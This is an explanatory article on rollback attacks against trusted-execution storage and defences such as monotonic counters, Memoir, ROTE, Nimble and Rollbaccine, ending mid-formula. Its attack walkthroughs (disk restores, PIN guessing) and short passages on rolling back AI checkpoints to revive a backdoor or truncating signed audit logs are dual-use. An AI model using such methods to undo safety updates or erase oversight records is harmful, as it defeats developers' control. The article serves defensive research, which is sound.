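# Rollback attacks on trusted-execution storage, and what they teach about protecting AI model checkpoints and audit logs

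## What is a rollback attack, and why do encryption and signatures not stop it?

In a rollback attack, an attacker gives a program an old copy of the program's own saved data. The copy passes every check for forgery because the program wrote it and nobody has altered it. Security researchers have studied the attack mostly on cloud servers, where a customer's program runs on a machine that somebody else controls, but any program that saves its progress and resumes from it after a restart has the same weakness.

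*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian et al., 2025) illustrates a rollback attack with a PIN checker of about ten lines that allows ten tries and keeps its count on disk. For each guess, the checker reads the count, adds one, and blocks the account if the result is above ten. Otherwise it writes the new count, waits until the disk has stored it, and only then compares the guess with the real PIN. Because the count is saved before the comparison, an attacker who cuts the power on seeing "wrong PIN" gains no extra tries.

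If the PIN has four digits, there are 10,000 possibilities, so ten guesses at a random PIN have a one in a thousand chance of success. Now suppose the attacker runs the machine and can copy its disk.

| What the attacker does | Count on disk afterwards | PINs tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the disk before the first guess | 0 | 0 |
| Enters 0000 to 0009, all wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Cuts the power and writes the saved copy back | 0 | 10 |
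| Restarts the program and enters 0010 to 0019 | 10 | 20 |
| Repeats, up to 999 restores in all | 10 | 10,000 |

The limit of ten tries applies only within each round, so the attacker can keep guessing over more rounds and, on average, finds the PIN after trying about half of the possible PINs.

*The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) showed that a rollback attack works on a real phone, with less than 100 dollars' worth of parts. In March of that year, after the FBI had failed to unlock a terrorist suspect's iPhone 5c, its director had told reporters that copying back the phone's flash memory would not work. Skorobogatov desoldered the memory chip, backed it up, tried six passcodes (a one-minute delay sets in after that), restored the old contents and started again. Each cycle took about 90 seconds, so a four-digit code needed at most 1,667 cycles, or about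 40 hours. The phone encrypted its storage with a key tied to its processor, so a memory chip from another iPhone failed in the test phone. The phone's own old data still worked because the encryption tied the data to a device and not to a point in time.

### What the cryptographic checks establish

Suppose the PIN checker's developer wants to protect the count. The simplest tool is a hash, a short value that a program computes from data so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. A hash stored beside the count detects accidental damage but little else, because an attacker who writes a new count can also compute a matching hash.

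A digital signature closes that gap. The program signs the count with a secret key, and anyone who holds the matching public key can check the signature. According to *digital signature*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, a signature verifies where data came from and that it is intact, and prevents the signer from disowning it later. The attacker can therefore no longer invent a count of 0, but can reuse the one the program signed before the first guess, because that signature is still valid after the tenth.

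Authenticated encryption hides the content as well. *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption* (McGrew, 2008) describes it as encryption that also provides a way to check the data's integrity and authenticity. The attacker can no longer read the count, but this barely hinders the attack, because an attacker who copied the disk before guessing knows which copy came first.

Signing and encrypting both need a secret key, and an ordinary program cannot hide one on a machine the attacker controls. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep the key secret because it is a part of the processor that runs code isolated from the machine's operating system and owner. An enclave is one program running inside a TEE. Intel's SGX isolates single programs, while newer designs such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine.

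An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so it has to keep lasting data outside the TEE, on an untrusted disk. It first seals the data, which means encrypting and authenticating it. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sealing key in SGX depends on the machine and on the enclave's identity, which can be a hash of its exact code. A tampered program gets a different key and cannot open the data. The unmodified enclave on the same machine must get the same key after every restart to read its own files, so it can also open every older copy it sealed with that key.

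The remaining tool is attestation, a signed hardware statement of which code a TEE is running. A customer can use it to confirm that the machine is running the unmodified PIN checker before sending it any secrets. Attestation correctly succeeds during a rollback attack, because the program is unmodified even though the authentic file it reads is old.

These checks all examine a given file or program. But whether a file is the latest version depends on whether a later one exists, which cannot be determined from the file itself. Even a trustworthy timestamp inside it would show only when the program wrote it, not whether the program has written anything since. The missing property is freshness, the guarantee that a program reading back its data gets the latest version it wrote.

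Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025) explain in *TEE Is Not a Healer* that after a restart, a TEE can check that it wrote the sealed state at some time in the past, but it cannot determine whether that state is the most recent. When Sam5 asked in *SGX enclaves*, a thread on Intel's support forum, whether sealed data came with any guarantee of freshness, an Intel account replied that the processor does not directly provide one.

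### State continuity, replay and cloning

Freshness is a property of data, and the corresponding guarantee for a program is state continuity. *Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, defines state continuity as resuming after an interruption in the same state as before it, and divides it into safety and liveness. Safety means that an adversary cannot force the program into an invalid state, or into a valid state by an invalid step. Liveness means that a crash cannot leave the program permanently stuck. The PIN attack violates the second part of the safety condition, because no legitimate step leads from a count of 10 to a count of 0, even though 0 is a valid state that the program was once in.

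The damage depends on what the program was keeping track of. In an example from Parno and colleagues, an attacker rolls back a password checker to undo a user's password change. *Chimera* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes servers that vote to agree on a shared log. If an attacker returns a server to its state before it voted, the server can vote again in the same round, and the group may end up with two conflicting decisions.

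Parno and colleagues distinguish rollback attacks from replay attacks. In a replay attack, the adversary records a message, such as an order to pay ten euros, and sends it again. The recipient can defend itself by numbering the messages and rejecting any number it has already processed. In a rollback attack, the adversary returns the recipient's own state to an earlier version, including its record of which numbers it has processed. A replay defence that depends on saved state therefore works only if that state is up to date.

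An attacker can also bring back an old version of the program itself. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) calls this software rollback: the attacker reinstalls an outdated enclave program, which may contain known security holes, to get at the data sealed under that version. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes both old user data and old program files as "authentic yet stale state". They need separate checks, because either can be out of date while the other is current.

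Cloning, or running several copies of one enclave at the same time, is easier to confuse with rollback because it can produce the same result. SGX does not limit how many copies of an enclave an operating system may start, and copies with the same code on the same machine share a sealing key. An attacker could start five copies of the PIN checker, give each its own copy of the file with a count of 0, and get fifty guesses. No count ever goes down, and each copy's history is in order, but there are five separate histories instead of one.

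In a forking attack, the attacker shows different users different histories of one system. Suppose Alice and Bob share a database that runs in an enclave. If the operator connects Alice to one copy of the enclave and Bob to another, Alice's updates never reach Bob, though both users are talking to attested, correctly working code. The operator can do this directly by cloning the enclave, but *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) points out that rollback also works. Even where the hardware can run only one copy at a time, the operator can stop the enclave, load Alice's version of the state, serve Alice, stop it again and load Bob's. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) counts starting several instances as a form of rollback, whereas Briongos and colleagues treat cloning and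 rollback as separate attacks because a defence against one may not stop the other.

### Why a restart is the weak moment

While a program is running, it can keep a hash of its saved data in protected memory and compare each read against it. This comparison detects an attacker who swaps in an older file during the run, which Chu and colleagues call an online rollback. To avoid detection, the attacker can first crash the program, which erases the protected memory, including the hash. The attacker then replaces the disk contents with an older copy and restarts the program. This is an offline rollback, and a program that can check only its own disk cannot detect it.

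Suppose the PIN checker restarts and reads a count of 3. The power may have failed after the third guess, or somebody may have made ten guesses and then restored a copy of the file from after the third. In both cases the program starts with the same code, an empty memory and a valid file containing a 3, so it has no basis for behaving differently. It could refuse to run after any restart, but then a single power cut would make it permanently unusable.

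One defense is to keep the data off the disk. The messaging service Signal lets users recover their encryption keys with a PIN and has to limit guesses for the same reason as the toy program. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Signal keeps the guess counts only in enclave memory, with copies in several enclaves so that a single crash doesn't erase them.

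### Detection and resistance

Defences differ in how much protection they provide. With rollback detection, the program rejects stale state. A PIN checker with this property, restarted on the count of 0, would detect the problem and stop. The attacker gets no more guesses, but the owner may also be locked out, since the current data could be permanently lost. Chu and colleagues describe detection as turning a rollback attack into a denial of service.

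Rollback resistance also recovers the current state. More precisely, Chu and colleagues require that the program always return to a state it could have reached after a crash without any attack. The PIN checker would recover its count of 10 and keep blocking guesses. Resistance requires a copy of the data itself, stored where the attacker cannot destroy it, whereas detection needs only enough reliable information to recognise old data, which can be a single number.

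A rollback-resistant system does not protect a program that fails to wait for its data to be saved. Suppose the PIN checker answered each guess without waiting for the new count to reach the disk. An attacker could see the answer, crash the machine before the count was saved, and so make guesses that were never counted. Chu and colleagues do not class this as a rollback attack, because the disk never returned to an earlier state.

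### What the attacker can and cannot do

The papers in this field share most of a threat model. The attacker controls the operating system and all other software outside the enclave, and can read, change or delete anything in ordinary storage or restore any old version of it. The attacker also controls the power, and so can choose when each crash happens. A malicious cloud operator would have roughly these powers, as would an intruder who has taken over the operator's systems. The processor, the enclave's code and the standard cryptography are trusted. Parno and colleagues exclude denial of service because the attacker could always switch the computer off.

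Most of these papers also exclude physical tampering and side channels, which are information leaks through things like running time. Liu and colleagues exclude cloning too. These exclusions keep the problem manageable, but they are not always safe in practice. Connell and colleagues do not exclude physical tampering. They describe hardware rollback, in which an attacker who can attach a device to the memory bus may be able to replace pages of an enclave's live memory with older ones. This undermines the plan of keeping counts in memory, so Signal's design tolerates up to two servers attacked this way in each cluster.

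*MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) does not exclude timing leaks. It considers an enclave that trains a prediction model on sensitive records, such as health data, and adds random noise so that the finished model reveals almost nothing about any one person. An attacker who rolls the enclave back can make it repeat the computation with fresh noise, then average the results. If the noise in each run is independent, averaging 100 runs reduces it to a tenth. An earlier defence, ElephantDP, let the enclave repeat the computation and restricted only the release of the answer. Kirschte and colleagues found that this is not enough, because the attacker can time each repeated run and accumulate the small timing differences. Their design limits the computation itself.

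The same gap should exist for the files that AI developers need to protect, though this is an inference from what signatures establish, not a reported attack. A model checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's weights. If a developer signs each checkpoint, the one from before a safety update still has a valid signature after the update. Likewise, if someone cuts the last 100 entries from an audit log of 1,000 individually signed entries, the remaining 900 signatures all verify. To detect the rollback, whoever loads the checkpoint or reads the log would need to know which version is the latest or how long the log should be, from a source the attacker can't alter.

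## How does a monotonic counter show that stored state is current?

A restarted enclave cannot tell from its own disk whether it is reading the latest version of its data. A monotonic counter, a protected number that a program can raise but never lower, gives the enclave something outside the disk to compare with. In the usual procedure, the program takes three steps each time it saves its state:

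1. Raise the counter by one.
2. Seal the new state together with the counter's new value.
3. Write the sealed file to the untrusted disk.

After a restart, the program opens the file it finds, reads the counter, and continues only if the two numbers are equal.

After six wrong guesses, the PIN checker's counter is at 6 and the file on disk is numbered 6. The seventh guess raises the counter to 7 and produces file 7, which the attacker copies. The eighth raises it to 8 and produces file 8. The attacker cuts the power, writes file 7 back and restarts the machine. The seal on file 7 is valid, but the file's number does not match the counter, which is still at 8, so the checker refuses to run. The attacker cannot change the number in the file without breaking the seal, and cannot lower the counter.

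The PIN checker could keep its guess count in the counter itself, but most programs need to save more than one number. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* describes how a single counter can protect many files from rollback. The program hashes each file, hashes those hashes into one short digest, and signs the digest together with the counter's value. Replacing any file with an older copy changes the digest.

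A counter on its own provides detection only, because it cannot bring back file 8 if the attacker deletes it.

### When the power fails between the steps

Suppose the counter rises from 7 to 8 and the machine loses power before file 8 reaches the disk. The newest file is then number 7, and the counter can never return to 7 to match it. The checker won't run without a file numbered 8, but only the checker can seal one. Parno and colleagues point out that an ordinary power cut can therefore make the program permanently unusable.

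Accepting a file that is one behind the counter would let an honest user recover, but it would also let an attacker go back one step after every guess. The attacker would get two guesses for each counter value, so the checker would allow twenty guesses instead of ten.

The program could instead save the file first and raise the counter afterwards. If the power fails between the two steps, the counter still stands at 7 and the program can still use file 7, provided the disk keeps that file until the counter has risen. But this order lets the attacker obtain two different files numbered 8. Suppose an enclave keeps an account balance, and file 7 records 100 euros.

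1. The attacker, who owns the account, orders a payment of 1 euro. The enclave saves a file 8 with a balance of 99, and the attacker cuts the power before the counter rises. No money has left the account.
2. The attacker restarts the enclave from file 7 and orders a payment of 100 euros. The enclave saves another file 8, with a balance of 0, raises the counter to 8 and pays.
3. The attacker cuts the power again and restores the first file 8. Its number matches the counter, so the enclave accepts it, and the attacker has 99 euros to spend again.

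The counter records how many updates have happened but not which ones. A hash of the new state, stored in protected memory instead of a number, would tell the two files apart. Parno and colleagues considered a scheme of this kind. The enclave first outputs its new state and its answer, both encrypted. It reveals the answer only after the machine has written both to disk and the enclave has recorded their hash. They rejected the scheme partly because every request needs two runs of the protected code. The more serious problem was that, between the runs, the attacker can see how long the computation took and how large the encrypted result is. If that is enough to recognise a wrong password, the attacker can skip the second run, and the guess is not counted.

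### Memoir: replaying only the same request

Memoir, the system that Parno and colleagues published in 2011, identifies a state by the sequence of requests that led to it. Protected memory holds a hash chain over those requests, which they call the history summary. The summary starts at zero, and each request changes it by the rule

Hₙ = Hash(Hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

where rₙ is the nth request and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The summary takes up 20 bytes however long the history is. To handle request 8, the system proceeds as follows:

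1. The untrusted software writes the sealed state 7 and request 8 to disk.
2. The enclave checks that state 7 carries the summary H₇ that protected memory holds.
3. The enclave replaces H₇ in protected memory with H₈.
4. The enclave carries out the request and returns the answer with a sealed state 8.

If the power fails after step 3, the disk still holds state 7 and request 8. The untrusted software gives both to the enclave, which computes Hash(H₇ ‖ r₈), finds that it equals the protected summary, and carries out the request again. An attacker with the 100-euro account cannot switch to a request for 100 euros after the first power cut, because that request produces a different hash and the enclave rejects it. The enclave can continue only by finishing the payment of 1 euro.

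Step 3 comes before step 4 to prevent an attacker from erasing evidence of a failed attempt. Suppose a password check takes longer when the password is wrong. If the enclave updated the summary last, an attacker could wait just long enough to learn that a guess had failed, cut the power, and continue as if the guess had never happened.

Running a request twice is safe only if the second run reveals nothing that the first did not, so Memoir requires the protected code to be deterministic. The code gets random numbers from a generator whose secret seed is part of the sealed state, and it gets the time of day from the request. An enclave that adds noise to its answers therefore adds the same noise each time a request is replayed, so an attacker cannot remove the noise by averaging the answers. But Memoir still permits repeated runs, so the timing leak that Kirschte and colleagues found in ElephantDP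 would seem to affect it too.

Memoir can also protect a program update, even though the updated version counts as a different enclave. The old version first checks that the developer approved the new one, then encrypts its state for the new version and moves to a final state in which it refuses all further requests. Because Memoir protects that final state like any other, restoring an earlier file does not make the old version accept requests again.

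Parno and colleagues measured the delay on an HP desktop computer, using a test program that only kept one kilobyte of state. Launching the isolated code took about 50 milliseconds, and encrypting and authenticating the state took about 7 more. Rollback protection added another 76 milliseconds, 43 to write the request to the hard disk and 33 to write the summary to protected memory. They note that a solid-state disk would shorten the disk write; the time to write to protected memory depends on the security chip.

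### Ariadne: one bit per update

In Memoir's basic design, every request rewrites a 20-byte hash, changing about half of its 160 bits. *Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) examines how little a program can write to protected memory and still have state continuity. Its design gives three guarantees. First, an attacker cannot pass off an old state as the current one. Second, once the enclave has accepted an input, it either continues with that input or never advances. Third, a loss of power at any moment never leaves the enclave permanently stuck. In the bank account example, saving the state before incrementing the counter did not provide the second guarantee.

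Ariadne flips only one bit of protected memory per update, and no design can flip fewer. If an update left protected memory unchanged, a restarted enclave given the old file would have the same inputs as before the update, so it would have to accept the file.

An ordinary binary counter can flip more bits than this minimum. Going from 7 to 8, for example, changes 0111 to 1000, which flips four bits. A Gray code orders binary numbers so that neighbours always differ in exactly one bit, with 7 written as 0100 and 8 as 1100. Flipping fewer bits reduces wear on the memory, which matters most in cheap devices. But the enclave still has to write to protected memory on every update, so a slow chip still limits how fast updates can happen.

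### What the proofs cover

These schemes work only if two writes happen in the right order, and people often make mistakes when they reason about ordering by hand. Parno and colleagues therefore wrote their safety proofs in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and checked them with a program. The proofs contain 243 definitions, 74 named theorems and 5,816 steps. One specification describes the ideal system, in which each request starts from the state that the previous one left. Another describes Memoir itself, with a disk, ordinary memory, protected memory and an attacker who can restart the machine and put almost anything into ordinary memory. The proof shows that everything that can happen in the Memoir specification corresponds to something the ideal one permits. This establishes that the design is safe, but does not cover the C code that implements it.

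A monotonic counter protects state only if the program uses it correctly, and mistakes in code are common enough to matter. A badly placed check can also leave room for cloning. *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs* (Jangid, Chen and colleagues, 2021) modelled the core of three open-source SGX applications in Tamarin, a tool that searches for a sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. One application kept its critical state in a monotonic counter, one in ordinary variables inside the enclave, and one in sealed files. Tamarin found a flaw in each, and the researchers confirmed that an attacker could exploit all three. After they corrected the programs, Tamarin proved the flaws were gone.

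Proofs of this kind depend on what the model includes. Tamarin treats everything in one modelled step as happening at once, so a model that increments the counter and saves the file in a single step cannot show what happens if the system crashes between the two. Tamarin also cannot measure elapsed time, so its proofs don't cover timing leaks.

The proof in *Formally Verifying a Rollback-Prevention Protocol for TEEs* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) has a similar limit. It concerns TIKS, a protocol that stores state in the memory of several machines, and shows that a machine recovering from a crash gets back the latest version number it had successfully stored. To keep the proof manageable, Wang and colleagues modelled only the version numbers and left out the stored data. But after badly timed crashes, two different TIKS states can have the same number, much like the two files numbered 8.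 The protocol leaves the application to choose between them, and the proof does not cover that choice. Wang and colleagues add that several other published rollback defences, including the multi-machine protocol ROTE, had no rigorous formal verification.

### The chips that hold the counters

A counter needs memory that survives a power cut and that the attacker cannot rewrite. In 2011 the most widely available memory of this kind was in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on the motherboard. The TPM specification called for at least four monotonic counters but required them to sustain only one increment every five seconds. Parno and colleagues tested three chips. Two allowed one increment every 3.55 and 4.12 seconds, respectively, and the third had no apparent limit.

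Memoir therefore used the TPM's general-purpose protected memory instead of its counters. The specification guaranteed only 1,280 bytes of this memory, and some of that was already in use. Manufacturers also expected the memory to last for only about 100,000 writes. At one write a second, it would wear out in just under 28 hours. At the fastest rate the slowest chip allowed, it would wear out in less than three hours.

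Intel's SGX originally had its own counters, which an enclave reached through a separate security processor. Matetic and colleagues measured them in 2017 and found that they were also slow, though they lasted longer.

| Protected memory | Measured by | Time per write | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM general-purpose memory | Parno and colleagues, 2011 | 34 to 82 milliseconds | about 100,000 writes |
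| SGX counter | Matetic and colleagues, 2017 | 80 to 250 milliseconds | about 1.05 million writes |

An enclave that raised an SGX counter every 250 milliseconds would use it up in about three days, while raising it once a minute would use it up in two years. Even reading the counter took 60 to 140 milliseconds. Matetic and colleagues also found that reinstalling Intel's supporting software or removing the motherboard battery deleted every counter on the machine, and whoever controls the machine can do either.

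These measurements come from old chips and should not be used to judge the speed of current ones, but they explain why researchers worked so hard to avoid protected writes. Memoir's second variant, an early example, keeps the running summary in a TPM register that resets to zero at a restart. Software can extend the register with a further hash but cannot set it to a chosen value. A special routine copies the summary into lasting memory just before shutdown. This takes two writes to lasting memory for each start of the machine. Parno and colleagues estimated that the memory would last more than 136 years, which implies about one start a day.

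This design needs a battery-backed power supply, because the routine has to run even when the mains power fails. An attacker could unplug the battery, so the enclave keeps one extra protected bit that marks the register as in use. If the bit is set and the register reads zero after a restart, that indicates the routine never ran, and the enclave does not continue. Without the battery, a power cut would therefore leave the enclave unable to continue, which is the problem Memoir was designed to avoid.

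In replay-protected flash memory, the storage chip itself checks each request. Phones and embedded devices often have a replay-protected memory block (RPMB), a small area of flash that accepts only writes authenticated with a secret key and numbered to match a built-in write counter. OP-TEE is an open-source system for running enclaves on Arm processors. According to *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, OP-TEE can use an RPMB to stop an attacker from reinstalling old enclave software, but leaves version management to the developer.

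PCs have a similar mechanism, the replay-protected monotonic counter, which Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hello Again*. It grew out of a 2013 Intel document and became an industry standard in 2021. The processor and the flash chip share a secret key that the manufacturer or owner can set only once. To raise a counter, the processor sends an authenticated request that includes the current value, so a recorded request is useless once the value has changed. To read the counter, the processor sends 12 freshly chosen bytes, and the chip returns them with the value and an authentication code. An attacker on the wires between them who replays an old answer would return the wrong 12 bytes.

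Many current laptops need these counters because they run the TPM as firmware inside a TEE on the processor instead of on a separate chip. Such a TPM has no lasting memory of its own, so it encrypts its state and saves it in the flash chip that holds the computer's startup code. Its record of failed PIN attempts is then as exposed as the toy PIN checker's, and the TPM depends on the flash chip's counter to show that the record is current. Werling and colleagues found that attackers with physical access could defeat this protection on some machines.

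### What current TEEs offer

Intel no longer offers SGX counters on Linux, the usual system for servers. It removed the underlying services from all Linux platforms starting with version 2.9 of its development kit, according to its support article *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, last reviewed in August 2021. The Windows kit still had the counter functions at that time. For Linux, the article mentions that some users use a TPM, and suggests that the enclave reach outside sources through the untrusted part of the application. The enclave would then have to check that each reply came from the TPM and was new, since the untrusted part could substitute an old one.

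The newer TEEs that isolate whole virtual machines never had such counters. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* notes that Intel TDX and AMD SEV lack them, and assumes that a developer adds a TPM, a separate hardware security module or a counter service. In a rented virtual machine, the TPM may be software that keeps its state in a file. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, warns that although providers often encrypt this file, encryption does not inherently protect it against tampering or rollback. Restoring an old copy of the file could therefore return the TPM's counter to an earlier value.

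Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026), in *CVM-Store*, conclude that a confidential virtual machine has to keep its counter with a trusted party outside the machine, and they built a storage system for AMD's SEV-SNP on that basis. They list AI model weights, model checkpoints and audit logs among the data it should protect. They note that rolling back weights could bring back a known flaw such as a backdoor, but they offer this as a reason for the design and do not report an attack on a deployed model.

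Each update to an outside counter requires a network round trip. CVM-Store reduces the number of trips by grouping writes into batches and confirming each batch with the counter service, at intervals that ranged from 1 to 281 milliseconds in tests. An attacker who crashes the machine can then undo any writes the service has not yet confirmed. That is at most one batch if the system waits for each confirmation, and at most two if it continues without waiting. This hardly matters for model weights that are written once, but a PIN checker would have to withhold each answer until the service had confirmed the batch containing that guess.

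The counter service must also authenticate its clients. If it accepted updates and queries from any program, an attacker could attach a valid counter to a modified copy of the virtual machine. CVM-Store therefore requires the machine to pass attestation before it receives its storage keys or connects to its counter, and again after every reboot.

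## Can other machines replace a trusted local counter?

A counter service outside the machine also has to store its counter values. If the service runs on a single computer, an attacker who controls that computer may be able to roll it back, and an ordinary breakdown stops every program that relies on it. Brandenburger and colleagues similarly object that central services shift the problem to another party and add a single point of failure.

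A group of machines can replace a trusted local counter. Each one keeps the latest version number in enclave memory, which an attacker cannot change while the enclave is running, so no machine needs a special chip. Restarting one machine wipes its memory, but the others still have the number. An attacker has to reset enough of the machines at once to pass off old data as current.

### How many machines a group needs

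ROTE, which Matetic and colleagues built for SGX, runs a helper enclave on each machine. The helper keeps a table of counters for all the applications on its machine, and protects the whole table with one counter of its own that the other helpers remember. When the PIN checker saves its eighth state, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The PIN checker asks its local helper to raise its counter to 8.
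2. The helper updates its table, raises its own counter and sends the signed new value to the other helpers.
3. The other helpers store the value and send back an echo of it.
4. The local helper returns each echo to its sender, which checks it and confirms.
5. Once enough confirmations have arrived, the helper seals its table and the PIN checker seals file 8.

After a restart, the helper requests its counter from the others and compares the highest value it receives with the number in its sealed table. The PIN checker then compares its own file with the table.

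ROTE needs n = f + 2u + 1 machines. Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a research blog on distributed computing, explains that f is the number of malicious machines the group can tolerate and u the number that may fail to respond. With one of each, the group needs four machines.

Suppose the four machines are A, B, C and D. The helper can wait for only three answers, because one machine may never respond. It stores the new value on A, B and C while D is not responding. After a restart, it receives answers from B, C and D. Any two sets of three machines out of four share at least two, in this case B and C, so even if B is malicious and returns an old value, C returns the current one. With three machines, the helper could wait for only two answers, and two sets of two might share only one machine, which might be the malicious one.

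A malicious machine can also refuse to respond, so u must be at least as large as f. Decentralized Thoughts points out that ROTE then needs 3f + 1 machines, the classical minimum for tolerating f machines that may behave in any way. It needs that many even though enclaves run only the correct code, because an attacker who can restart an enclave from its initial state can make that code contradict itself. Suppose machines A, B and C have to agree on 0 or 1, and the attacker controls B's host and delays all messages between A and C. The attacker starts B with the input 1 and lets it talk only to A, until A decides on 1. Then the attacker restarts B with the input 0 and lets it talk only to C, until C decides on 0.

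Two measures together reduce the minimum to 2f + 1 machines. Each enclave generates a new key whenever it starts, and the group agrees on a list of currently valid keys. After the restart, B would have a key that was not on C's list, so C would ignore B until the group admitted it as a new member. Three machines are then enough to tolerate one failure.

On a fast local network, a ROTE update took 1 to 2 milliseconds, compared with 80 to 250 for an SGX counter. When Matetic and colleagues spread the machines over distant locations, the delay rose to hundreds of milliseconds. The application must call ROTE's library whenever it saves or loads state. ROTE can detect a rollback but can't restore the latest data, because the group stores only counter values. *ReplicaTEE* (2018) lists further limits: an administrator must set up the group in advance, its membership is fixed, and the application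 must run on one of the group's machines.

### Letting the clients remember

Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), by Brandenburger and colleagues, needs no additional servers because the application's clients store the information needed to detect a rollback. The enclave numbers every operation and keeps a hash chain of them all. Each reply includes the operation's number and the current hash, which the client stores and sends back with its next request. The enclave halts if these values don't match its own record of that client's last operation.

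Suppose Alice changes a shared password in operation 8, and the attacker then restores the state from after operation 7. Alice's next request carries the number 8, but the restored enclave has a lower number on record for her, so it stops. Bob's last operation was number 5, which matches the restored record, so he can carry on and will get the old password.

Against a forking attack, LCM guarantees only that the operator can never merge the separate histories without a client detecting it. To help clients notice sooner, each reply includes the number of the latest operation known to have reached a majority of clients. If that number stops rising, a client may have been cut off, and it can hold back anything important until the number catches up.

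LCM assumes that all clients are honest and trust each other. This makes it unsuitable for the PIN checker, because the client may be the person guessing the PIN, who would want to discard the record of the last ten attempts.

The developer has to write one function that processes an operation and another that converts the application's state into bytes, and each client needs LCM's library. In tests on a simple database, LCM with batching reached 72 to 98 percent of the throughput of the same database in SGX without rollback protection. In those tests, the server did not wait for writes to reach the disk. When it waited for every write, as it must to survive a crash, LCM without batching reached 69 percent. A version that used a simulated hardware counter processed 12 operations a second.

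### A ledger kept by several enclaves

*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) describes a cloud service that keeps an append-only ledger for each application. The ledger is a hash chain in ordinary, untrusted cloud storage. A few enclaves called endorsers, three in the tests, hold only the latest entry of each ledger in memory. They can add an entry or sign the latest one, but their code has no function for returning to an earlier entry.

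To save its state, the application signs the state together with its position in the ledger and appends it. To read it back, the application sends a random number, and the endorsers sign that number along with the latest entry so that nobody can reuse an old reply. The application accepts the reply only if it has matching signatures from a majority of endorsers. Any two majorities of three endorsers share at least one endorser, which has received every completed update. Each endorser also generates a new key whenever it starts, so it cannot rejoin the group under its old identity after a restart.

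An application with a lot of data can keep it in any storage service and put only a hash in the ledger. If the application crashes after saving the data but before updating the ledger, the stored copy is one step ahead of the ledger. The application then uses the signed copy to add the missing entry. This avoids both the lockout and the bank account attack that are possible with a simple counter, because the ledger records which state came eighth, not just that there were eight states.

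Customers have to trust the TEE hardware and about 2,300 lines of Nimble's code, which include the endorser and a component that checks signatures for the application. Angel and colleagues put the trusted code at 5,100 lines for Narrator, a comparable service, and 11,000 for TEEMS, which runs a whole replication protocol inside the enclave. They kept Nimble small partly so they could prove its core protocol safe with a program verifier.

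Speed depends mostly on the underlying storage. With data held in memory, Nimble handled about 50,000 requests a second, nearly all within 3.2 milliseconds. With Azure's replicated table storage, it handled about 2,600 appends a second, each typically taking 30 to 40 milliseconds and occasionally up to two seconds.

Adapting an application can take more work than running it. Angel and colleagues needed three person-months and 1,689 lines of code to connect Nimble to HDFS, a widely used distributed file system. They recorded only every hundredth operation in the ledger, so at peak load an attacker had a window of tens of milliseconds in which to undo recent changes.

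They describe Nimble as a way to detect rollback, whereas Chu and colleagues class it as resistant to rollback. The difference seems to depend on whether the cloud storage keeps every entry. If it does, the application can recover its latest state. If the provider deletes entries, the endorsers can still show that entries are missing but cannot restore them.

### Copying the disk

Rollbaccine, by Chu and colleagues, works below the file system, so the application doesn't need to change. It intercepts each disk write, encrypts it and copies it to one or more backup machines. Every machine keeps hashes of the disk's contents in enclave memory. When the main machine restarts, it fetches the hashes from the most up-to-date backup, checks its whole disk against them and replaces any block that does not match. The program then starts on a disk in a state that an ordinary crash could have left,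 so Rollbaccine provides rollback resistance.

Waiting for the backups at every write would be slow, so Rollbaccine waits only at the writes that programs already mark as having to survive a crash, such as the PIN checker's new count. It copies the rest in the background, since a disk may lose those anyway if the power fails. To tolerate f failures, it can use anywhere from f + 1 to 2f + 1 machines. By default it uses two, which saves money, but if either fails, the program stops until somebody replaces the failed machine.

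How much Rollbaccine slows a program depends on how often the program forces its writes to disk. The database PostgreSQL, whose 1.3 million lines of code would be impractical to adapt by hand, lost 15 percent of its throughput. In most tests, the slowdown was at most 19 percent, but a simulated mail server that forced every fourth operation to disk lost 71 percent. On HDFS operations that write data, Rollbaccine was 208 times as fast as a version of Nimble that recorded every operation separately. Chu and colleagues ran that comparison themselves, though one of Nimble's designers reviewed the experiments.

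Recovery is slow. It took almost 18 minutes after a simulated attack on a machine with a 600-gigabyte disk, including 11 minutes to restart the machine in Azure.

### Why recovery is the hard step

If machines never restarted, a majority vote would settle the matter. Restarts are unavoidable, though, and a restarted machine has either an empty memory or a disk that the attacker may have rolled back. The obvious remedy is to ask a majority of the others and copy the most recent answer. Keshavarzi and colleagues warn that this is fundamentally unsafe, and a group of three machines is enough to see why. Suppose that A, B and C all hold version 7 and a client is writing version 8:

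1. A stores version 8, confirms it and crashes.
2. A restarts with an empty memory, asks B and C, and copies version 7 from them.
3. The delayed message reaches B, which stores version 8 and confirms it.
4. The client now has two confirmations out of three and regards version 8 as saved.
5. A later reader asks A and C, and both return version 7.

Only one machine crashed, and all three followed the rules. A's confirmation was true when A sent it but no longer true when the client relied on it. Keshavarzi and colleagues found that some earlier designs with a recovery procedure had their own safety errors, while other designs could get stuck.

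*TeeDAO* (2026) names RR, the system behind TEEMS, as the work that formalised the restart-rollback fault model. In this model a machine always runs the correct program but may resume from an old state. Keshavarzi and colleagues work with a broader version that includes permanent crashes, and they calculate how many machines a group needs to store a single value reliably. If fixed limits hold for the whole run, the minimum is

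n = 2k + min(b, r) + 1

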